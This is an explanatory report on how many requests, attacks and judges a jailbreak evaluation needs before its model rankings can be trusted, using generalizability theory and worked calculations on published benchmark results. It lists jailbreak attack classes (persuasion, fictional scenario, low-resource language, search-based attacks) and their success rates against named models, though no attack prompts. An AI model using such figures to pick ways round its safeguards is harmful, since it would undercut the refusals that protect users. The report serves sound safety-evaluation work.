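# How many prompts and graders a jailbreak evaluation needs before its model rankings can be trusted

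## What does a jailbreak evaluation measure, and what would make its ranking trustworthy?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. In a jailbreak evaluation, testers send disguised harmful requests to several models, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the testers rank the models by how often they gave harmful answers. AI companies and outside researchers cite such rankings as evidence that one model is safer than another, or that a new version improves on the old one.

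A ranking is weak evidence if a different but equally sensible test would have produced a different order. Testers choose the requests, the attacks, the number of responses and the judge, and the models' responses vary by chance. How large a test must be for its ranking to be trustworthy depends on how much each of these factors affects the order and on what the success rate counts.

### One test, from request to ranking

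In an invented example, a tester compares two *target models*, Aster and Birch. The tester starts with 200 *requests*, each asking for something harmful in plain words. An *attack* is a method of rewording or wrapping a request to try to get the model to answer it. The tester applies one attack, from the persuasion class, to every request, and each result is a *prompt*, the text the model receives. Each model gives one response to each prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. A *judge*, here another language model with written instructions, labels each response harmful or not. It labels 12 of Aster's responses harmful and 6 of Birch's, so the attack success rates are 6% and 3%, and the tester ranks Birch as more resistant.

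Real tests work the same way on a larger scale. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) put 7,826 requests to three Anthropic models, using two classes of attack on all three. A fast scorer flagged possible successes, and five judge models, each from a different vendor, then reread them. Franco counted a success only when at least four of the five judges rated the response harmful. Attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1 (8.19%), followed by Opus 4.8 (5.76%) and Fable 5 (2.72%).

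### What "attack success rate" counts

The phrase covers several different quantities. The invented test used the simplest, the *one-response rate*. The tester draws one response for each prompt and reports the share that the judge calls harmful. A real attacker can make more than one attempt, and many published tests also make several. They report an *any-of-K rate*, for which the tester draws K responses per request and counts the request as broken if the judge calls any of them harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this is a fraction of requests, not responses. With K = 100, a request that yields one harmful response scores the same as one that yields 100.

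The effect of K is easy to work out for a single request. Suppose each response has probability p of being harmful, and the tries are independent. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, the formula gives 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries, although the model is equally likely to answer on any single try in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks, in which each new prompt builds on earlier refusals, or for sets of requests that differ in difficulty.

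Differences in difficulty between requests can change a ranking. Suppose Aster has a 60% chance of answering each of 20 requests and never answers the other 180, while Birch has a 3% chance of answering each of the 200. With one response per request, the expected rates are 6% and 3%, as before. With 50 responses per request, Aster answers practically all of its 20 weak requests at least once, or 10% of the total. Birch answers 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%, which reverses the ranking (illustrative numbers, own calculation). Putting Aster's 6% average into the same formula would give 95% instead of 10%, because the formula holds for one request at a time and the averaging has to come afterwards.

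The ranking of real models can also depend on the number of responses. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests and fitted a curve to how p varies across requests. For a random-perturbation attack judged by one widely used classifier, the fitted curves imply one-response rates of about 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B (own calculation), so Llama looks clearly better on one response. It looks slightly worse on a thousand, where the any-of-1,000 rates were 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama.

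Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that other definitions are in use, often under the same name. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule that requires agreement across repeated verdicts.

| Counting rule | What scores as a success | Effect of adding tries or options |
|---|---|---|
| One-response rate | The judge calls the one response to a prompt harmful | None on average |
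| Any-of-K rate | The judge calls at least one of K responses to a request harmful | Rises with K |
| Any-attack rate | At least one of several attacks works on the request | Rises with the number of attacks |
| Best-attack rate | The one attack with the highest average over all requests supplies the score | Rises with the number of attacks, but never above the any-attack rate |
| All-of-k rate | The judge returns "harmful" on every one of k verdicts | Falls as k grows |

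The choice substantially affects the success rate. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. Franco reports percentages of attempts, where an attempt is one attack on one request. A search-type attack can try many prompts in a single attempt, so the 8.19% for Fable 5.1 is not comparable to a one-response rate.

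Which of these rules is appropriate depends on the threat being studied. An any-of-K rate suits persistent attackers with automated tools, while a one-response rate is better for estimating what a single attempt would produce. A percentage has no clear meaning unless it is reported with its rule and, where one applies, the value of K.

### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate accurately measure its quantity.

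Their leading example comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. An optimization-based attack had a success rate of 0.31. A new attack, which varied the model's generation settings, had a rate of 0.89, and the study concluded that it was more effective. The 0.31 came from one response per request. For the 0.89, the experimenters drew 392 responses per request, 8 under each of 49 settings, then had a scoring model pick the most promising one and the judge rule on it. The 0.89 is in effect the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. Measured this way, a request with a 1% chance of success per response (p = 0.01) counts as broken 98% of the time.

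Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that measures two-year survival on the new treatment but three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would not fix the mismatch. A fairer test would have given the optimization attack 392 chances too, drawn from the wordings it tried during its search. Much of the new attack's apparent strength came from the counting rule. When the researchers reran the settings experiment on the same 100 requests, the one-response rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's output more random.

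Comparisons of models can fail the same condition in less obvious ways. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, and by then had replaced the attacker model, the AI system that writes the attack prompts. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could therefore come from the change of attacker as well as the change of target. Franco acknowledges this, and defends the direction of the difference but not its size.

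A jailbreak evaluation can fail to measure safety because of its requests or its judge. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from an earlier benchmark. By their reading of the policy the benchmark relied on, answering would clearly break the rules in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. If a model answers most of these requests, we learn very little about its safety. A judge's errors distort a ranking most when they are more frequent on one model's responses than on another's, because using the same judge for every model does not cancel that difference.

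### Random and systematic error

*Random error* comes from chance. For example, the sample may happen to contain several of Aster's weak requests, or Birch may happen to refuse a request it might have answered. These accidents tend to cancel out as the sample grows. *Systematic error* pushes the result in the same direction every time, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

In the invented example, with 200 requests and one response each, the measured gap between Aster and Birch is 3 percentage points. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is about 2.1 points. Four times as many requests would halve the standard error to about 1 point (own calculation).

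Now suppose that 5% of the requests in the tester's pool are harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Birch answers all of them, Aster declines all of them, and the judge counts every answer as a success. The expected rates become 5.7% for Aster and 7.9% for Birch, so Aster appears more resistant (illustrative, own calculation). A test of 200 requests will sometimes give the right order by chance, but a test of 20,000 requests from the same pool will almost certainly give the wrong order, with a very small margin of error.

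Chouldechova and colleagues call the sampling problem one of reliability and the systematic problem one of validity, and they focus mainly on validity. Test-size calculations mostly address reliability, and are worth doing only after someone has checked that the requests are harmful and that the judge is fair to each model.

### What a trustworthy ranking claims

"Birch gave in less often than Aster on these 200 prompts, with these responses and this judge" is what Chouldechova and colleagues call a descriptive claim. It reports a past result, so if the counting is right, no further evidence could make it false. People who consult a ranking nearly always want an inferential claim, that Birch would come out ahead again on another reasonable draw of requests, attacks, responses and judges. A trustworthy ranking has to support that claim. Calling Birch "safer" is an evaluative claim, which also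 depends on whether refusing such requests is a good way to define safety.

Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) make a similar distinction for AI tests in general, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

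The two claims are not equally uncertain, even when they rest on the same data. If the tester sends the same 200 prompts to Aster and Birch again, the chance that Aster shows the lower one-response rate is about 3%. If the tester also draws 200 new requests from a large pool with the same make-up, the chance is about 6%, because the number of Aster's weak requests in the sample now varies too (illustrative, own calculation). A new attack or a new judge would add uncertainty that neither figure includes.

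Franco's data include the individual verdicts of all five judges, so the models can be ranked under different voting rules. With these five judges, Fable 5 has the lowest success rate whether the rule requires one harmful verdict, all five, or any number in between. The order of the other two models depends on the rule. If one harmful verdict is enough, Opus 4.8 does worse, with a success rate of 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If two are required, they are nearly level, and if three or more are required, Fable 5.1 does worse. Franco advises reporting the order of these two models together with the voting rule.

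Whether a ranking can be trusted depends on what counts as a "reasonable" draw. Generalizability theory starts from that decision. This method from educational testing divides the error in a score into variance components, one for each source or combination of sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to ratings by language models, states that researchers must specify which other conditions would have been equally acceptable, and that for prompts this decision is substantive rather than technical. A tester who includes only persuasion attacks can claim a ranking for persuasion attacks, but must also sample from the other classes of attack to claim one for jailbreaks in general.

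## How does generalizability theory divide the error in a safety score?

A student's mark on an essay exam depends partly on which questions were asked and who marked the answers. Classical test theory, an older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term, X = T + E, so it can't show whether adding questions or adding markers would reduce the error more. Generalizability theory splits the error by source. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam published the first comprehensive account of it in 1972, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which recent papers applying the method to AI usually cite alongside Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*.

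The method has two steps. In a *G-study* (generalizability study), a tester collects a trial set of scores and estimates how much each source contributes to their variation. In a *D-study* (decision study), the tester uses those estimates to predict how precise a test with a different size or layout would be. In a jailbreak evaluation, the target models correspond to students, the requests and attacks to essay questions, and the judges to markers. The models are the *objects of measurement*. A *facet* is a set of test conditions that the tester would accept as substitutes for one another, such as the set of all suitable judges.

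### The parts of one score

Take the score that model m gets on request r, under attack a, from judge j. It is usually 1 for a harmful response and 0 for anything else. Generalizability theory writes it as a sum of effects, with a letter for each thing involved:

X = μ + (m + r + a + j) + (mr + ma + mj + ra + rj + aj) + (mra + mrj + maj + raj) + (mraj, e)

The grand mean μ is the average over all models and all acceptable conditions. The model effect m is one model's average minus the grand mean. The effects r, a and j are the corresponding differences for a request, an attack and a judge. For example, some requests draw harmful answers from every model, and some judges are strict with every model. An interaction such as ma is what remains of a model's average under an attack after subtracting the grand mean and the separate effects of the model and the attack. If Aster gives in more often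 than average, and persuasion attacks work better than average, adding those two effects to the grand mean predicts a score for Aster under persuasion. The interaction is the difference between Aster's actual average under persuasion and that prediction.

The final term combines the four-way interaction with everything the formula leaves out, including random variation in a model's wording. With only one response per cell, a tester cannot separate the two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that without repeated trials, a model's particular weakness on one item is indistinguishable from an unlucky draw.

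Each effect has a variance, called its *variance component*. The 15 components in this design add up to the total variance of single scores. A model's *universe score* is the average it would get over every acceptable request, attack and judge. The component for models, σ²(m), is the variance of universe scores across models, which is the signal a ranking is meant to detect.

### What cancels when models share a test

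Suppose Aster and Birch face the same requests and attacks and the same judges. Subtracting one score from the other removes every effect that does not involve a model:

X(Aster) − X(Birch) = difference in m + differences in mr, ma, mj, mra, mrj, maj and (mraj, e)

A hard request or a strict judge lowers both models' scores by the same amount, so its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Seven of the 15 components (r, a, j, ra, rj, aj and raj) cancel in this way, however large they are. Only the seven interactions that involve the model can put two models in the wrong order.

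The cancellation holds only when the objects share the same conditions with the same weights, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) states for tests of AI agents. A design in which every model meets every condition is *crossed*. If Aster gets one set of requests and Birch another, the requests are *nested* within models, and the luck of drawing an easy set becomes part of the difference between them. Jailbreak tests can become nested unintentionally. An adaptive attack writes new prompts for each target, so two models can face the same attack and the same requests but see different prompts.

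Nesting does not harm a ranking when it affects every model equally. For example, a tester could give each request its own pair of judges, as long as both judges grade every model's response to that request. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan analyzes the equivalent case for essays and finds slightly less relative error when each question has a new pair of raters than when one pair grades all the questions. More raters take part, so each rater's quirks have less effect on the scores.

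A factor with an average effect near zero can still have large interactions with other factors. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, sending questions either directly or through a scaffold (software that organizes a model's work). The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet on the same sycophancy questions, a scaffold that splits up the task lowered Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a difference of 35.6 points between the two effects.

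An interaction can change the gap between two models without changing their order. In a hypothetical example, a strict judge halves both rates, taking Aster from 6% to 3% and Birch from 3% to 1.5%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, and on a percentage scale the theory counts this change as a model-by-judge interaction. Hardy and colleagues avoid some of this by working with log-odds, which, unlike percentages, have no lower or upper limit.

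### Fixed and random facets

A facet is *random* if the tester treats its conditions as a sample from a larger set and wants the ranking to hold for that set. It is *fixed* if a repeat of the test would use the same conditions. The *universe of generalization* is the set of repeats the tester has in mind.

Treating a facet as fixed rather than random changes which variance counts as error. In Brennan's essay example, students answer three questions, and two raters mark each answer. When both facets are random, a student's special strength on one question is error, because the test could have used other questions. If the questions are fixed, that strength counts as part of what the test measures. The coefficient for ranking students then rises from 0.74 to 0.88 for the same exam, but the result no longer supports any conclusion about other questions. Brennan also notes that at least one facet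 must be random. If every facet is fixed, all error variances are zero by definition, and the ranking is purely descriptive.

Simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* show the same effect when language models do the grading. A panel of three grading models has a coefficient of 0.93 when treated as a sample of possible graders and 0.98 when treated as fixed. The higher figure is legitimate only for claims about what this particular panel would decide.

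The choice of the object of measurement matters just as much. Hardy and colleagues analyzed 22 agent benchmarks in which the same models ran inside different scaffolds. Coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 when the object was the complete system, model plus scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 when it was the underlying model. A buyer choosing between finished products could therefore rely on these rankings far more than a researcher comparing the models inside them.

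In a jailbreak test, requests are nearly always random, because the 200 requests in a benchmark are only a sample of the possible harmful ones. Attacks are harder to classify. A company checking a patch against three known attacks can treat them as fixed. An evaluator making a claim about jailbreaks in general must treat attacks as random, and even then a sample of today's attacks only supports claims about attacks like them.

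### Relative error, absolute error and their coefficients

A published score is an average over many cells, and averaging shrinks the components. The rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions for every facet it names. For n_r requests, n_a attacks and n_j judges, all crossed and random, the *relative error variance* is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mr)/n_r + σ²(ma)/n_a + σ²(mj)/n_j + σ²(mra)/(n_r n_a) + σ²(mrj)/(n_r n_j) + σ²(maj)/(n_a n_j) + σ²(mraj,e)/(n_r n_a n_j)

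Every term contains m, because only these terms can disturb a ranking. The *absolute error variance* adds the terms that move all models together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(a)/n_a + σ²(j)/n_j + σ²(ra)/(n_r n_a) + σ²(rj)/(n_r n_j) + σ²(aj)/(n_a n_j) + σ²(raj)/(n_r n_a n_j)

Absolute error matters when the score itself will be used, for example if a company promises to release a model only when its jailbreak success rate is below 5%. A lenient judge can understate the rate enough that the company releases a model that is actually above the limit, even if the model rankings don't change.

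Each kind of error has a coefficient between 0 and 1:

Generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(δ))

Dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(Δ))

Φ cannot exceed Eρ² because its denominator includes at least as much error. In Brennan's essay example, the variance components are 0.25 for students, 0.06 for questions, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for student-by-question, 0.04 for student-by-rater, zero for question-by-rater and 0.12 for the rest. With three questions and two raters, relative error is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, so Eρ² is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Absolute error is 0.12, so Φ is 0.25/0.37, or 0.68.

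*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines the coefficient as the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. A value of 0.50 therefore means a correlation of about 0.71, not a 50% chance that a ranking is right.

An older shortcut, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts the reliability of a test made k times as long. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give it as

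ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This formula works when there is one random facet. With two or more, it overestimates the gain from lengthening only one. In Brennan's example, the formula predicts that doubling the number of questions will raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85. The actual figure is 0.82, because the student-by-rater term is still divided by only two raters. The formula would also overestimate the gain for a jailbreak tester who doubles the requests but keeps one judge.

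### A G-study by hand

Nguyen and colleagues' main benchmark is small enough to work through by hand. It covers three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), eight attacks and 50 requests, with responses scored by three automatic judges. The calculation below uses the judge that seems to assess content most closely, a larger Qwen3 model following written instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. This judge, called SR-Q, rates whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing the response is. Nguyen and colleagues count a combined score above 0.5 as a success. The calculation leaves out their results for the same 50 requests sent without an attack.

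| Attack class | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Attack mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Fictional scenario | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| In-context demonstration | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Persuasion | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Iterative refinement | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gradient search | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Genetic search | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
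| Rewriting | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| **Model mean** | **0.10** | **0.47** | **0.23** | **0.27** |

Each entry is the share of the 50 requests for which the attack succeeded against that model. The means are this report's own calculations. The published table gives only totals over requests, and this calculation uses one judge, so attacks are the only remaining facet and the statistical model reduces to X = μ + m + a + (ma, e).

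The calculation starts with three *mean squares*, each a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of deviations free to vary).

The squared distances of the three model means from the grand mean add up to 0.0713. Multiplying this sum by 8, the number of attacks behind each mean, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of models, gives a mean square for models of 0.285.

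For attacks, do the same with the eight attack means, multiplying by 3 and dividing by 7. This gives 0.071.

The interaction is calculated from the difference between each cell's actual score and the score predicted from its row and column. The predicted score for Vicuna under persuasion is 0.47 + 0.53 − 0.27 = 0.73, but its actual score was 1.00, a deviation of 0.27. Squaring all 24 deviations, adding them and dividing by 14 (2 × 7) gives 0.032.

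The interaction's mean square estimates its component directly. The other two mean squares each contain some interaction as well, so it has to come off first:

σ²(ma,e) = 0.032

σ²(m) = (0.285 − 0.032) / 8 = 0.032

σ²(a) = (0.071 − 0.032) / 3 = 0.013

The variance between models and the model-by-attack variance are both 0.032. With one attack, the coefficient Eρ² is therefore 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.032), or about 0.50. With eight attacks, the error falls to 0.032/8 = 0.004 and Eρ² rises to 0.89. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for k = 8, as it should with a single facet. Φ is 0.41 with one attack and 0.85 with eight (all own calculations). Eρ² would take these same two values if each model had faced its own separate sample of attacks, because the attack effect would no longer cancel when models are compared.

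The raw table shows the interaction. Six of the eight attacks, used alone, would rank the models in the same order as the overall means, with Llama 2 most resistant and Vicuna least. But the fictional-scenario attack succeeds most often against Qwen3, at 0.50, while Vicuna and Llama 2 are almost level at 0.32 and 0.30. Qwen3 has the best score of the three under the low-resource-language attack.

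Having only 50 requests explains little of that interaction. A success rate p measured on 50 independent requests has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/50, which averages about 0.003 over the 24 cells, less than a tenth of the interaction's 0.032. Testing an unlimited number of requests would remove this noise but raise the coefficient for eight attacks only from 0.89 to 0.90 (own calculation). Most of the rest reflects attacks that work better on some models than on others, together with chance variation in the attacks' own searches, which the study did not repeat. If the tester cares only about these eight attacks, the interaction counts as signal, sampling noise is the only error left, and the coefficient is about 0.99 (own calculation, treating the noise in each cell as independent).

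### Adding the three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the attacks by keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and with a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of responses. The choice of judge greatly changes the measured success of some attacks. Averaged over the three models, low-resource-language attacks succeed 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under SR-Q. They rank first of eight under the first two judges and last under SR-Q. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

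The models' averages keep the same order throughout:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna | Eρ², one attack | Eρ², eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| SR-Q | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 0.50 | 0.89 |

(Own calculations from the published rates, without the plain requests.)

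Keyword matching has the highest coefficient of the three, although it is the crudest measure of harm. Eρ² measures consistency, so a judge that repeats the same errors can still have a high coefficient.

With three judges in the table, the G-study can include judges as a second facet. The arithmetic follows the same pattern as before, and produces seven components:

| Source of variation | Component | Effect on the ranking of models |
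|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.020 | Signal |
| Attack | 0.001 | Cancels |
| Judge | 0.061 | Cancels |
| Attack × judge | 0.039 | Cancels |
| Model × attack | 0.008 | Error |
| Model × judge | 0.006 | Error |
| Model × attack × judge, and residual | 0.016 | Error |

(Own calculation.)

About two thirds of all the variation comes from how strict the judges are in general and how they treat particular attacks. The attack-by-judge component is the same for every model, so the order of models holds while the order of attacks does not. When ranking attacks, this component counts as error, and it is about 40 times the size of the attack component. With eight attacks and one judge drawn at random, the coefficient for ranking the three models is 0.69, which is fairly good. With three models and one judge, the coefficient for ranking the eight attacks is 0.02, so the same dataset is useless for that purpose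 (own calculations).

The figure of 0.69 is lower than the 0.89 from SR-Q alone because the earlier calculation used only one judge and couldn't separate out judge error. NCME calls this "the problem of one". When a study has only one condition of a facet, that facet's effects merge with others and bias the reliability figures. Here, the model-by-judge interaction was included in the model component and counted as real differences between models. The same problem remains for requests, because all eight attacks used the same 50. If Vicuna happens to be especially weak on those requests, its score is too high for every attack, and the published totals can't be used to detect the error.

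Absolute scores are much less dependable. With eight attacks and one random judge, Φ is only 0.21, because the entire judge component of 0.061 now counts as error (own calculation). These data give some support to the claim that Llama 2 is more resistant than Vicuna, but almost none to any particular percentage for either model.

Based on the variance components, doubling the attacks to 16 would raise Eρ² from 0.69 to 0.73 (own calculation). Spearman–Brown predicts a larger rise, to 0.82, but the model-by-judge term stays at 0.006 until the tester adds a judge.

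### How far to trust these estimates

Three models are very few for estimating the variance between models. A standard formula, which assumes normally distributed effects, gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to more than 0.99 for the coefficient of 0.89 (own calculation). The judge components are also estimated from only three judges, which are hardly a random sample of sensible ones. One of them is keyword matching, which few testers would now choose, and the estimates could be quite different without it.

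The models were also easy to tell apart. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and their average success rates under SR-Q differ by 37 points. Nguyen and colleagues ran Qwen3 at different generation settings from the other two, so its score partly reflects those settings. They do not claim that their results apply to deployed systems or that the differences are statistically significant.

The attacks had unequal budgets: the fictional-scenario attack got one response per request, the low-resource-language attack got the best of four, and the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 before selecting among five. The table therefore mixes one-response success rates with rates closer to the chance that any of K tries succeeds. Each attack had the same nominal budget on every model, so a general advantage from extra tries is part of the attack component and cancels when models are compared. The number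 of tries can still affect some models more than others, and that difference stays in the model-by-attack interaction.

The scale's lower limit of zero also contributes to the model-by-attack interaction. Llama 2 scored exactly zero under three attacks. A stronger attack can raise Vicuna's rate while Llama 2 stays at zero, which counts as an interaction even if the attack is better in general. The SR-Q judge has not been independently validated in this setting either, and the same Qwen3-30B model helped build two of the attacks it later judged.

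These weaknesses affect the specific values far more than the method. A pilot study with more models and several comparable judges would use the same arithmetic, or software that does the same calculation with fewer restrictions on the data.

### The coefficient depends on which models take the test

Eρ² has σ²(m) in the numerator, so it describes a test and a group of models together. Keep the eight attacks and the model-by-attack component of 0.032 from the hand calculation, and imagine giving the test to groups of models that are closer together:

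| Spread of true model scores (standard deviation) | Error variance with eight attacks | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points (as in the benchmark) | 0.004 | 0.89 |
| 9 points | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| 4.5 points | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| 2 points | 0.004 | 0.09 |

(The first row comes from the benchmark; the others are illustrative. Own calculation.)

The test is equally precise in every row, because the standard error of a difference between two models is √(2 × 0.004), about 9 percentage points, whichever models are compared. That is small enough to rank two models that are 37 points apart, but far too large if they are only 2 points apart.

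Real models that resemble each other may respond to attacks in similar ways, which would make the coefficient fall less. Dropping Vicuna from the SR-Q table leaves Llama 2 and Qwen3, which are 13 points apart. The model component then falls from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interaction falls from 0.032 to 0.011. With eight attacks, the coefficient is 0.84, but it would have been 0.65 if the interaction had stayed the same (own calculation). These numbers are very rough because they come from only two models, but they suggest that a tester should estimate the interaction on models like the ones to be compared.

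Larger studies find the same dependence. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine language-model judges score the general answer quality of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on questions from four sets. Differences between systems accounted for roughly 4% to 19% of the variation in scores, depending on the set. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets, which makes the models whose safety rankings attract the most attention the hardest to separate.

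For Gringras's six leading models, the coefficient for a composite safety score from the four benchmarks was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the composite could be worthless or very good for ranking these models, and Gringras advises against using it to decide whether to deploy one.

Anand treats the smallest detectable difference between two systems as the main result and reports the coefficient as an interval. The detectable difference depends on relative error, which had tens of thousands of degrees of freedom in that study, and its uncertainty was about 7% either way. The coefficient also depends on the variance between systems, which has one fewer degree of freedom than there are systems, and the uncertainty on that variance exceeded 100%. The equivalent for a jailbreak ranking is to publish the standard error of the gap between two models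 next to Eρ², and to name the models behind the coefficient, since a value of 0.89 on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 may not hold for next year's models.

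## How much does the ranking depend on the requests and attacks chosen?

The totals that Nguyen and colleagues published cannot show whether the three models would have ranked in the same order on a different 50 requests. The order may also depend on the attacks and their settings, which testers usually take from other researchers' published work.

### Hard requests and uneven requests

The choice of requests can change a ranking when the gap between models varies from request to request. In a hypothetical test, Aster answers one request 50% of the time and Birch answers it 47% of the time, while their rates on a much harder request are 4% and 1%. Aster is 3 points worse on both, so a tester could use either one. Now suppose Aster answers a fraud request 10% of the time and Birch never does, while Birch answers a privacy request 4% of the time and Aster never does. Aster's average is still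 3 points higher, but a tester who happened to pick only privacy requests would reverse the ranking. This variation is called the model-by-request interaction, and the error it causes shrinks only as the tester adds requests.

Item response theory, another method from educational testing, describes how well each request separates models. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely is

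P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of safety, b is the request's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*. Take two models one unit apart and a request whose difficulty lies halfway between them. With a = 2, their chances of responding safely differ by 46 percentage points. With a = 0.2, they differ by 5 (illustrative, own calculation). Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this formula to 5,067 items from eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) adds that some safety benchmarks have much more uniform items than others.

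As long as the discrimination a is positive, the safer model stays ahead on every request, so unequal discrimination changes the size of a gap without reversing it. A reversal requires requests that measure more than one kind of safety, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they do. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, and three factors explained 77%. HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used lists of harmful requests, fell under different factors, with a correlation of 0.65 between them. Some of that separation may come from the judges, since AdvBench scores responses by matching strings of text and HarmBench uses a language model.

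The choice of list also changes the rates themselves. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, swapped the request sets of five benchmarks while keeping the scoring method fixed, and the unsafe rates had a median standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Some of that variation is common to all models and cancels when they are compared, but only if they all get the same list. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested attacks on different lists drawn from one pool. Without any attack, the success rate under the same judge was 11% on one list and 5% on another. A tester who gave one of those lists to Aster and the other to Birch could measure a 6-point gap even if the two models were identical.

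Testers seldom draw requests at random. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) started with about 12,000 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and kept those that drew unsafe answers from at least two of 12 screening models. Within each type of hazard, they then kept the 75 prompts to which the most models had responded safely. Two reviewers chose 24 that were clear and easy to combine with attacks. This sensibly avoids wasting effort on requests that no model will answer, but the resulting model ranking applies to requests that most models refuse and a few answer, a narrower set than harmful requests in general.

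### Rewording a request

A tester also has to choose how to word each request. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) used a collection called ParaGuard to study how wording affects refusals. They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and generated five paraphrases of each, filtering out any that strayed too far from the original meaning or barely changed the text. They sent the prompts to nine models with randomness turned off. For each refusal, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and calculated a confusion score from differences in how the model processed the two texts. The *confusion rate* is the share of refusals with a score of at least 0.75.

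Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. This suggests that two models with equal refusal rates can differ in how consistently they treat similar wordings. The confusion rates exaggerate the difference, though, because they apply a cutoff of 0.75 to confusion scores whose averages were fairly close, at 0.737 and 0.670. The confusion rate also doesn't measure how often a paraphrase changed the model's decision, and the prompts were harmless, so the study can't supply an error component for a jailbreak test.

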